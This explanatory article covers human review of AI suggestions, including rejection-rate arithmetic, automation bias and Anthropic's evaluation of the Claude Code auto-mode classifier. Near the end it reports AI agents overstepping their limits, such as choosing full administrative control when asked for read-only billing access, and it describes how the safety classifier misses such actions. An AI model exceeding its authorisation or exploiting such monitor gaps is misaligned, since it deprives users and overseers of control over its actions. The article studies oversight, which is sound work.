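# Human Review of AI Suggestions: Automatic Acceptance, Accept-or-Reject Review and What Rejection Rates Show

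## What it means to accept automatically or to review each suggestion

An AI suggestion is an output that takes effect only if a person or program accepts it. It may be a document label, a text edit, a code change, a diagnosis, or a command that a software agent is ready to run. The organisation using the system decides how acceptance works. Automatic acceptance means that every suggestion takes effect without anyone checking it first. In item-by-item review, a person accepts or rejects each suggestion before it takes effect.

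People use "human in the loop" to describe both item-by-item review and several looser arrangements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the person was there to prevent unintended harm; in work on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to give responses that became training data. A single click on an "approve" button can now serve all three purposes, so the phrase alone is little guide to how much checking goes on. The amount of checking also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

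A small clerical task shows how the arrangements differ. Companies publish their greenhouse-gas emissions in tables inside long reports, and anyone who wants to compare companies needs those numbers in a database. An AI can read the tables and propose a figure for each company, year and category of emissions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, built a review screen for this task as part of an experiment. The screen shows a company's table and, above it, one figure "according to the AI", followed by the question "Is this correct?" For a company called Jelmoli the figure is 533 tonnes for 2020, in the category called Scope 3, which covers indirect emissions such as those from business travel. The table has 533 under 2020 and 869 under 2019, so the suggestion is sound. Had the figure on offer been 869, it would have been wrong, though the number does stand in the table.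 The reviewer marks the figure as correct or incorrect, and in one version of the screen must also type in the right value after choosing "incorrect". (The researchers wrote the suggestions by hand, copying kinds of error that they had seen a language model make.)

### From a person at every step to no person at all

Item-by-item review is the slowest arrangement. In the study by Beck and colleagues, participants took an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one. At the later pace, a thousand figures take a little over thirteen hours. But reviewers can keep any wrong figure they are shown out of the database if they notice the error.

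Researchers disagree about whether reviewing each suggestion counts as oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, follow a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, in which a person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an output without them, and "on the loop" if the process runs by itself and the person can step in to change or stop it. On that account, oversight in the strict sense happens on the loop, and someone who must approve every output provides no oversight if they approve as a matter of routine. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate monitoring plus intervention where a risk calls for it, and their examples include a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a single patient. The disagreement is partly about terminology, and under either definition an approval step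 does not establish that anyone is monitoring the AI.

In batch review, the person sees many suggestions together and can accept them all at once. If the screen lists fifty figures above an "accept all" button and the reviewer spends two minutes on it, that is 2.4 seconds a figure, a twentieth of the time that participants took in the item-by-item task. Batch review can in principle stop everything that item-by-item review can, because it shows every figure, but the procedure doesn't make the reviewer read them. If the reviewer accepts them all, the log shows fifty acceptances whether the reviewer studied the list or glanced at it. A list makes some errors easier to see, such as one figure a thousand times larger than its neighbours, but it hides others because there is rarely room to show the source table beside each number.

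With watching and interrupting, the AI enters figures into the database as it produces them and continues unless the person watching halts the run. The time this takes depends on the system's speed. If it gets through a thousand figures in ten minutes, the watcher spends only ten minutes but has 0.6 seconds for each figure. At that speed, the watcher can notice a general problem, such as every figure coming from the wrong year, but has little hope of catching a single bad number. The harm then depends largely on whether people can undo the errors. Someone can correct a wrong database entry the next day, but a deleted file or a payment may be impossible to recover by the time the watcher reacts. Mitchell and colleagues write that users of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal, face intermediate actions and outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

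People can also review an AI's answers after they have been given. In the project that Faas and colleagues followed, university tutors read logs of at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The students already had their answers by then, so the tutors could not stop a wrong one, and their comments could only improve later answers.

An automated checker is a second program that accepts or blocks suggestions in place of a person. It takes human time to build, but almost none for each check after that. A simple checker for the emissions task might search the table for the proposed number. It would block 583, a one-digit error, if no cell held that value, but it would pass 869 for 2020 because 869 appears in the 2019 column. A better checker would also check the column, but it might still pass a figure for one country when the task's rules ask for the whole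 company. A second AI model used as the checker can handle more than fixed rules can, though both models may make the same mistake where a table is confusing.

Automatic acceptance takes no review time, but it lets every error through. Wrong figures are noticed only later, when somebody uses them, if at all. People may still oversee such a system. Gaube and colleagues describe a layer of "systemic" oversight in which developers review aggregate results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system.

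Organisations often combine these arrangements. For example, a checker can approve the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. The person then reviews only a selected group of suggestions, which probably has a far higher error rate than the whole stream, so their decisions are a poor guide to how good the AI's suggestions are overall.

### Four outcomes of a review

A suggestion is sound or wrong, and the reviewer accepts it or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes.

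| | The suggestion is sound | The suggestion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewer accepts it** | Sound suggestion accepted | Missed error |
| **The reviewer rejects it** | Wrong rejection | Caught error |

Three rates are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI suggests 100 figures, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 8 of the wrong figures and 4 of the correct ones. The error rate is the share of the AI's suggestions that are wrong, here 10%. The rejection rate, often called the override rate in medicine and the courts, is the share of all suggestions that the reviewer rejects, here 12%. The catch rate is the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer rejects, here 80%. The reviewer has also missed two errors, which Beck and colleagues call "undercorrection", and wrongly rejected four correct figures, which they call "overcorrection".

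Anyone with access to the system's log can calculate the rejection rate, but the error rate and the catch rate require knowing which suggestions were wrong, which the log does not record. Beck and colleagues could calculate both because experts had already established the right value for every table. Few workplaces have such a record of correct answers. An organisation that wants to know its catch rate can have experts re-examine a sample of decisions, or it can deliberately insert wrong suggestions and count how many the reviewers reject.

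The purpose of the review determines which boxes of the table matter. Gaube and colleagues list several levels of effective oversight. At the error detection level, the overseer has to identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding level, synergy, requires the person to step in on erroneous outputs and leave well-functioning ones alone, reliably enough that person and AI together do better than either would alone. A reviewer who rejected every figure would catch every error but would not achieve synergy, because they would also reject every correct figure.

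The meaning of "false positive" depends on the system. For an AI that makes suggestions, it is a needless suggestion. For example, software for reading head scans marks a bleed in a healthy brain, or the extraction system proposes a Scope 3 figure for a company that published none. This kind of wrong suggestion does harm if someone accepts it. For a checker that blocks actions, a false positive is a safe action blocked, and the harm is that something useful did not happen. In the table's terms, a reviewer who accepts the suggesting system's false positive has missed an error, while the checker's false positive is itself a wrong rejection. A vendor who advertises "fewer false positives" may therefore be promising fewer needless alerts or fewer interruptions to good work. It is clearer to use the term only for needless suggestions and to call the checker's mistake a blocked safe action.

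### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Much of the vocabulary for reviewers' mistakes comes from aviation research of the 1990s. Airlines and regulators had increasingly automated the cockpit, largely to reduce human error. By 1991, incident reports suggested that pilots had come to rely mainly on some warning devices that were meant as a backup in case they skipped a check, after those devices had worked dependably for long periods.

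Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking the available evidence. In *Automation*, the final report of a research project for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that result. A commission error happens when a person follows a machine's wrong directive without verifying it or despite other evidence against it. In the emissions task, a reviewer makes this error by marking 869 as correct when the right number is one column away. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

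Item-by-item review can miss errors of omission. If the AI overlooks an emissions table, it makes no suggestion, so the reviewer has nothing to reject. The figure is then missing from the database, but the omission isn't counted under any of the four outcomes, so the catch rate can be 100% no matter how many figures are missing. To find them, someone has to check the company's report without relying on a suggestion to prompt them.

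Skitka also considers two explanations for commission errors. People may never look at the other evidence, or they may look at it and give it less weight than the machine's advice. Putting the source table next to the suggestion on the screen, as Beck and colleagues did, makes it easy to check, but does little for a reviewer who looks at the table and still trusts the AI over it.

A missed error does not prove automation bias. In the emissions task, some of the wrong suggestions violate the definitions in the instructions, and a reviewer who didn't understand those definitions might well have chosen the same wrong figure without AI. Attributing the error to the suggestion requires knowing how people perform without it.

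Complacency means paying too little attention to a machine that usually works. Researchers long treated it as a separate subject from automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research on both, explains the two together in terms of attention. According to the review, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, which suggests that a complacent operator may simply be busy. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem among users of AI agents, "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

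The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, a distrust of algorithmic decisions and a preference for human ones. Beck and colleagues, citing Dietvorst and others (2015), note that people grow more averse after they see an algorithm make a mistake, even where it does better than humans overall. Automation bias leads reviewers to miss more errors, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject more correct suggestions. The same reviewer can show both, perhaps trusting the AI on digits and doubting it on definitions.

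### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument that it is inherently difficult for a human to check a good machine is older than the term "automation bias". *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants in which computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stayed on for emergencies. Designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the hard tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These tasks require skills that fade without the daily work the computers have taken over. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

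The operator's other remaining task is monitoring. Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Reviewing figures one at a time is more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit does not apply directly. Still, if one figure in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who spends 48 seconds on each will work for an average of 80 minutes between errors. Requiring people to do something at every step does not guarantee their attention either. Plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

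Bainbridge saw another, more serious irony in a company installing an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asking the operator to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the person cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. How far this applies to AI suggestions depends on the task. The emissions reviewer has the answer on the screen and needs only patience and the definitions to check a suggestion. A doctor reviewing a diagnosis drawn from faint patterns in a scan may have no independent way to verify it, and is much closer to Bainbridge's operator.

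Bainbridge proposed automatic alarms for rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm system, or any other automated checker, fails. Bainbridge also proposed that the computer should work by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. One popular remedy for wandering attention was to make the computer fail more often on purpose, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting it. Planted errors carry some of that risk, although they do not make the underlying system less reliable if the organisation tells its reviewers about them and removes them before they take effect.

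## The arithmetic of rejection rates

The rejection rate, R, depends on three quantities that a system's log does not contain: the error rate, e, the catch rate, h, and the wrong-rejection rate, f, which is the share of sound suggestions that the reviewer rejects. Caught errors are a share e·h of all suggestions and wrong rejections are a share (1 − e)·f, so

R = e·h + (1 − e)·f

Epidemiologists use the same equation for imperfect diagnostic tests, with a positive result in place of a rejection and a sick person in place of a wrong suggestion. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains that the share of positive results cannot by itself give the share of people who are sick, because the equation has three unknowns and a survey supplies only "one piece of information".

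R is a weighted average of h and f, so it must lie between them. If a reviewer does better than chance (h is larger than f), a rejection rate of 2.6% means that they reject at most 2.6% of sound suggestions, but their catch rate could be anything from 2.6% to 100%.

### The errors that remain after review

Under automatic acceptance, a share e of the accepted suggestions is wrong. After review, the share is

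e(1 − h) / [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the number of missed errors, and the denominator is the number of suggestions the reviewer accepted, 1 − R of the total. The result is lower than e whenever h is larger than f. A reviewer who rejects wrong and sound suggestions at the same rate doesn't change the error share, however many suggestions they reject.

Three hypothetical reviewers are each given the same 1,000 suggestions, 50 of which are wrong. The careful reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong suggestions and 19 sound ones, a rejection rate of 5.9%. The random reviewer rejects the same percentage without reading any of them. The inattentive reviewer also rejects 19 sound suggestions but catches only 7 of the wrong ones.

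| | Wrong suggestions rejected (of 50) | Sound suggestions rejected (of 950) | Rejection rate | Share of accepted suggestions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic acceptance | 0 | 0 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Careful reviewer | 40 | 19 | 5.9% | 1.1% |
| Random reviewer | about 3 | about 56 | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Inattentive reviewer | 7 | 19 | 2.6% | 4.4% |

The careful and random reviewers have the same rejection rate, but the careful reviewer removes most of the errors, while the random reviewer leaves the share of errors among accepted suggestions about the same. The inattentive reviewer's lower rate doesn't prove inattention either. Suppose the AI improves until only 8 suggestions in 1,000 are wrong, and the careful reviewer catches 6 of them and wrongly rejects 20 of the 992 sound ones. The rejection rate is then 2.6%, the same as the inattentive reviewer's, but only 2 of the 974 accepted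 suggestions are wrong. If the rejection rate falls from 5.9% to 2.6%, the AI may have become much better or the reviewer may have become inattentive.

Checking the rejections does not distinguish the two reviewers either. The inattentive reviewer was right in 7 of 26 rejections (27%). The careful reviewer with the improved AI was right in 6 of 26 (23%), because there were so few errors to find. Lewis and Torgerson give a similar example from cattle testing, in which about 1% of a herd has tuberculosis and a blood test wrongly flags only 3.5% of healthy animals, yet just 20% of the positive results are correct. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to check the suggestions they accepted for errors.

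The formula for leftover errors also works when people review only part of the stream. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) consider a system that scores a language model's answers, sends the most doubtful to a person and releases the rest. The error share among the released answers is e(1 − h) divided by the share released, where h is now the share of errors that the score picks out for review. If 5% of answers are wrong and the most doubtful tenth contains 60% of the errors, about 2.2% of the released answers are wrong. Gulati and Wunder warn that once e and the share under review are fixed, the catch rate and the leftover error share determine each other. A vendor who reports an improvement in both is therefore reporting the same improvement twice.

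### What a known error rate adds

Suppose an independent test has established that 5% of the AI's suggestions are wrong. Caught errors cannot outnumber rejections, so e·h is at most R. The catch rate h is therefore at most R/e, and at least e − R of all suggestions were wrong and accepted. For the inattentive reviewer, with R at 2.6%, the catch rate is at most 52% and at least 24 errors in every 1,000 suggestions got through. The true catch rate is 14%, and 43 errors in every 1,000 suggestions got through. Both figures are much worse than the bounds, which assume that every rejection was correct.

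The bound can show that review is poor but not that it is good. The careful and random reviewers both reject 5.9% of suggestions, which is more than e, so the bound does not limit either one's catch rate. Their rejection rate does show that each wrongly rejected at least R − e of all suggestions, or 9 in 1,000.

These calculations hold only if e is the AI's error rate on the work under review. If the AI was wrong 5% of the time on a difficult benchmark but is wrong 2% of the time in daily use, a bound based on the 5% figure counts errors that never existed as ones the reviewer missed. Experts can avoid this by checking a random sample of the suggestions the reviewer saw. They can then also estimate h directly from what the reviewer did with each error they find, although at a 5% error rate a sample of 200 would contain only about ten errors.

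Someone who knows h and f can instead work backwards from the rejection rate to the error rate:

e = (R − f) / (h − f)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the epidemiological version of this formula. The formula fails when h equals f, because a reviewer who rejects at random has the same rejection rate whatever the AI's error rate. The result can also be very sensitive to the value used for f. With the careful reviewer's figures (R of 5.9%, h of 80% and f of 2%), the formula correctly gives an error rate of 5%. If the organisation believes that f is 4%, the formula gives 2.5%.

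In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, which a separate study had measured on only 32 people without HIV. An organisation that measured f on a few dozen suggestions it knew to be sound would likewise get a very uncertain corrected estimate.

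### When review is worth its cost

A lower error share does not by itself justify review, since checking takes time and wrong rejections throw away good work. Let L be the loss from a missed error, G the value of a sound suggestion, and c the cost of one check. Automatic acceptance yields (1 − e)·G − e·L per suggestion on average. Review yields (1 − e)(1 − f)·G − e(1 − h)·L − c. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition for review to do better:

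e·h·L > (1 − e)·f·G + c

The left side is the loss the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the good work they reject plus the cost of their time.

In the emissions task of Beck and colleagues, participants eventually took 48 seconds per figure, so a thousand checks would take 800 minutes. If a sound suggestion saves five minutes of looking up the figure by hand, the careful reviewer's 19 wrong rejections add 95 minutes, for a total of 895. Since this reviewer catches 40 errors, review saves time overall if a missed error causes more than about 22 minutes of later work. An inattentive reviewer who takes just as long catches 7 errors, so a missed error would have to cause more than two hours of later work for review to save time.

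If the inattentive reviewer glances at each figure for five seconds, the threshold drops to about 25 minutes, close to the careful reviewer's. This makes inattentive review look better than it is, because when each missed error wastes an hour, the careful reviewer saves about 1,500 minutes over automatic acceptance and the inattentive one saves about 240. The condition compares review only with no review, so an arrangement can meet it and still be far from the best one available.

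For a reviewer who rejects suggestions at random, h and f are equal, and the condition holds only if e·L is greater than (1 − e)·G. In that case the AI's suggestions do more harm than good on average, and the organisation would do better to switch the system off.

L should be the average loss from the errors that the reviewer catches, which may differ from the average over all errors. A reviewer who catches 40 misplaced decimal points and misses 10 payments to the wrong account has a catch rate of 80% but may have prevented very little of the loss. G also depends on the procedure. If a person redoes every rejected suggestion by hand, the organisation loses the time this takes but still gets the result. c need not be the cost of checking a whole case, because a person can check just some parts of it. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for choosing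 which parts to send to a person when the budget is limited.

### Ability and willingness to reject

A reviewer may reject more suggestions because they have become better at spotting errors, or just because they have become more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on how people perceive faint stimuli, distinguishes between these causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to the oversight of AI.

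Each suggestion gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it looks. Wrong suggestions look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever lies above some threshold. The distance between the groups is the ability to discriminate, written d′. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The careful reviewer in the example has a d′ of 2.9, the inattentive one about 1.0 and the random one zero.

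Moving the threshold changes h and f together. Suppose we tell the careful reviewer to be stricter, and they now catch 95% of errors. They are no better at telling right from wrong, so d′ is still 2.9 and they also reject about 10.5% of sound suggestions. Out of 1,000 suggestions, they catch about 48 of the 50 errors and reject about 100 of the 950 sound ones, which raises the rejection rate from 5.9% to almost 15%.

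In one experiment with AI models as reviewers, the rejection rate rose almost entirely because the models rejected more sound work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, half of them sound and half with one planted error. Some recommendations came with an account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work. The overall rejection rate was about 69% with no account and 80% with a detailed one. The models rejected about 99% of the faulty recommendations without an account and all of them with a detailed one, while the share of sound recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Their ability to tell sound recommendations from faulty ones, measured by d′, stayed roughly level, at 2.4 and 2.7. Two models from Anthropic changed little, but Alibaba's went from rejecting 58% of sound recommendations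 to 96% when the account included an explicit claim that the assistant had verified them.

People can be poor at discriminating too, even when they reject a lot. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets in which people received AI advice on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. When the advice contradicted a person's own view and was wrong, people rejected it 80% of the time. When it contradicted their view and was correct, they still rejected it 66% of the time. Those two figures give a d′ of only about 0.4. The 80% looks like vigilance, but most of it is reluctance to change one's mind. (Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a "hit", whereas Chen and colleagues count rejecting wrong work, so their threshold figures have opposite signs.)

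A single accuracy figure mixes a reviewer's ability with their threshold for rejecting suggestions. The careful reviewer makes 29 wrong decisions in 1,000, and so would a reviewer who rejected no sound suggestions but missed 29 of the 50 errors. The second reviewer's mistakes may be far more dangerous. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about AI decision aids in general, and argues that researchers should measure how an aid shifts people's thresholds as well as how well they perform.

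The best threshold for rejecting a suggestion depends on L, the loss from a missed error, and G, the value of a sound suggestion. Once the reviewer has looked at a suggestion, they should reject it if its chance of being wrong is above G/(L + G). If a missed error loses 60 minutes and a sound suggestion is worth 5 minutes, the threshold is about 8%. A good reviewer in this position will often reject suggestions that are probably fine, so a high proportion of wrong rejections is not evidence of poor reviewing.

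The frequency of errors also matters. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives a general calculation of the best threshold from the frequency of the thing to be detected, the detector's ability and the ratio of costs to benefits. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, for 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the detailed account prevented 7 missed errors and added 105 wrong rejections. It was therefore worthwhile only if a missed error was at least 15 times as bad as a wrong rejection. If 5% of recommendations were wrong and the models behaved the same way, the account would prevent less than one missed error and add about 200 wrong rejections, so a missed error would have to be about 285 times as bad.

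### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

None of these calculations can replace an estimate of h. An organisation can estimate h by planting errors, which means inserting wrong suggestions on purpose, and counting how many the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer rejects 16 of 20, the estimate is 80%, but with so few trials the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. If the reviewer rejects 80 of 100, the interval is 71% to 87%. The organisation can estimate f in the same way by inserting suggestions known to be sound.

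The method assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. Harlan Mills proposed a similar method for software testing in 1972, in which developers would add artificial defects to a program and use the share that testers found to estimate how many real defects were left. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports that later critics found it difficult to create realistic defects and argued that artificial ones were much easier to find. Planted errors that are too easy to find make the catch rate look too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation of their 99% result. The evidence against every wrong recommendation was on the screen, so the result may not apply to concealed errors. Reusing real errors that the AI made in the past, and that experts discovered later, is probably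 closer to normal work than inventing new ones.

Reviewers must also treat the planted errors like any others. They may not do so if they can recognise a test, or if there are enough planted errors to change the work. In a stream with 5 real errors per 1,000 suggestions, adding 20 planted ones makes errors about five times as common, which could keep reviewers more alert than usual.

### Measuring the catch rate with a second reviewer

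A second reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed, using a method biologists developed for counting animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch carries a mark, the first batch was probably about half of the population.

Suppose reviewers A and B check the same 1,000 suggestions separately, and experts confirm which of their rejections were correct. A caught 40 errors, B caught 30, and 24 errors appear on both lists. A therefore caught 24 of the 30 errors that B found, or 80%. If A caught the same share of all errors, the total is 40/0.8 = 50. The general formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, is

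N = n₁ · n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer caught and m is the number that both caught. Here it is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The two reviewers together found 46 different errors, so about 4 remain. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, derive the formula for software inspections and note that the inspectors may differ in skill, but that every defect must be equally easy to detect.

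The method needs a record of which errors each reviewer caught, because totals alone do not give m. (*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers another method for when m is unknown.) Whether A catches an error must also have no bearing on whether B does. B must not see A's decisions, but that is not enough if both reviewers find the same errors easy. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are easy and 20 are hard, and each reviewer catches 27 easy ones and 3 hard ones. They will have about 25 in common. The formula then gives a total of 36 errors and a catch rate of 83%, but the true figures are 50 and 60%. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in disease registers, where two sources that tend to record the same patients make the estimate too low.

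*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tests language models as reviewers on material with 150 known errors. Two reviews by the same model found 64 errors in total, while one review by each of two different models found 85, so a different model was the more useful second reviewer. Both models found 35 of those 85 errors. With that overlap, the Lincoln-Petersen formula would estimate at most 103 errors, however the finds were divided between the two models, which is at least 47 too few.

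Human inspectors produce the same bias. In 1997, Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method with software professionals at NASA, using requirements documents whose defects were already known, including a cash-machine specification with 29 defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, versions that allowed some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended a version of this kind, but that experience of using it in practice was still needed. Few organisations will pay four people to check every suggestion, though they might pay them to check a sample.

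Error rates and reviewers' accuracy can even be estimated without experts to confirm the rejections. Lewis and Torgerson describe a design by Hui and Walter that applies two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. For AI suggestions, two reviewers would both check two batches, one with many more errors than the other. The six unknowns are an error rate for each batch, and a catch rate and wrong-rejection rate for each reviewer. Each batch supplies three independent counts of who rejected what, so the two batches give just enough to solve for all six. The design works badly if the batches have similar error rates, and it requires the reviewers to be independent.

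### Measuring the catch rate from later outcomes

Some missed errors become known later without anyone searching for them. A patient returns with a bleed that nobody saw, or a customer complains about a wrong charge. If the organisation also checks which rejections were correct, it can estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch by dividing the caught errors by all known errors, caught or missed. This method takes little effort and uses real errors, but it assumes that every missed error is eventually discovered and that someone traces it back to the suggestion.

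Undiscovered errors make the estimated catch rate too high. The inattentive reviewer caught 7 errors and missed 43, so the true catch rate is 14%. If only 9 of the 43 missed errors are discovered within a year, the apparent rate is 7 out of 16, or 44%. The overestimate is greatest for errors that are hardest to notice afterwards, such as a slightly wrong figure in a large database.

A similar gap appears whenever people investigate only what somebody has flagged. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of decisions, by people and by language models, about which publications to include in a literature review. Of the 316 eligible publications the researchers verified, 7 appeared in only one set, always one made by people. But a publication could enter the list only if at least one of the original screening procedures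 had put it forward, so the study cannot count the eligible publications that all of them missed. Rejected suggestions raise a different difficulty because they never took effect, so there is usually no outcome to observe. If a doctor rejects an AI's recommendation to operate, the patient's later health shows what happened without the operation, but someone still has to judge whether the operation would have helped.

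## Direct comparisons of automatic operation and human review

Researchers can find out what a human reviewer contributes by giving the same suggestions to a person and to whatever would replace the person. Anthropic, an AI company, did this with Claude Code, a program in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer before most actions that could change something, while in auto mode an automated checker decides instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that auto mode was now the standard setting on the company's individual and team plans, and supported the decision with an experiment that used planted errors.

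### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so an approval did no damage. The checker assessed the same commands.

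The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the checker blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the checker allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
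| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer who could also block commands would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from the checker's 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If one command in a thousand is this dangerous and a developer spends five seconds on each prompt, each extra catch would take about 244 hours of reviewing. Without the checker, the same developer would catch a dangerous command about once every ten hours. The extra reviewing might be worth it where one mistake could destroy a company's database, but hardly worth it for routine coding.

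The testers blocked 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the checker blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands the checker missed were probably harder for people to catch too. As a result, the Lincoln-Petersen formula underestimates the number of dangerous commands. It gives about 978 (143 × 937 / 137), which is 75 too few.

The figure of 943 also assumes that people would review commands the same way with the checker running. They might well pay less attention if they knew a program had already passed the command.

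### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop may reflect who was still being tested at that point, unless the command's timing was random. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and testers who click through quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

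A more serious objection is that the testers were not working on their own code and would have lost little or nothing if a test project had been ruined. When a missed error does so little harm, it makes sense to reject a suggestion only if it is almost certain to be wrong. Some testers may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway. A developer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read the command carefully before approving it.

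Other features of the experiment probably helped the testers. They knew someone was watching them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake by an AI agent often looks like a sensible step. It is hard to say which influence was stronger. With 1,053 sessions, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so almost all the uncertainty is about whether the experiment resembled real work.

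The checker's 89% is uncertain because Anthropic does not report how many different commands it planted. If many testers saw the same few, the checker was tested on far fewer than 1,053 different commands. Anthropic also published no measure of how often the testers or the checker rejected harmless commands.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers let it run longer without interruption. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, but Anthropic designed the comparison and chose what to publish. Still, people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the checker, and only a strong bias could produce a gap that large if there were no real difference. The experiment is good evidence that people who click through dozens of prompts catch few dangerous commands. It did not measure what a careful engineer would catch when reviewing one important change.

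### A checker in place of the reviewer

Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* describes Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode differs from both item-by-item review and automatic acceptance. A separate setting skips permission checks altogether.

Claude Code lets low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. The classifier checks the others in two stages. The first is fast, gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic does not want the agent to be able to persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look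 for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic reports that someone in its own offices asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch before the change took effect.

Anthropic had published the classifier's error rates in March 2026, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the safe ones. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach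 that nobody noticed. Anthropic also generated 1,000 dangerous actions artificially, and the classifier missed 5.7% of them.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission for it.

Adding the second stage makes the classifier block far fewer safe actions but miss more dangerous ones. On its own, the first stage blocked 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases. At those rates, in a million actions of which a thousand are dangerous, it would block about 85,000 safe actions and miss about 66 dangerous ones. The two stages together would block about 4,000 safe actions and miss about 170 dangerous ones, which is nearly 800 fewer blocked safe actions for each additional miss.

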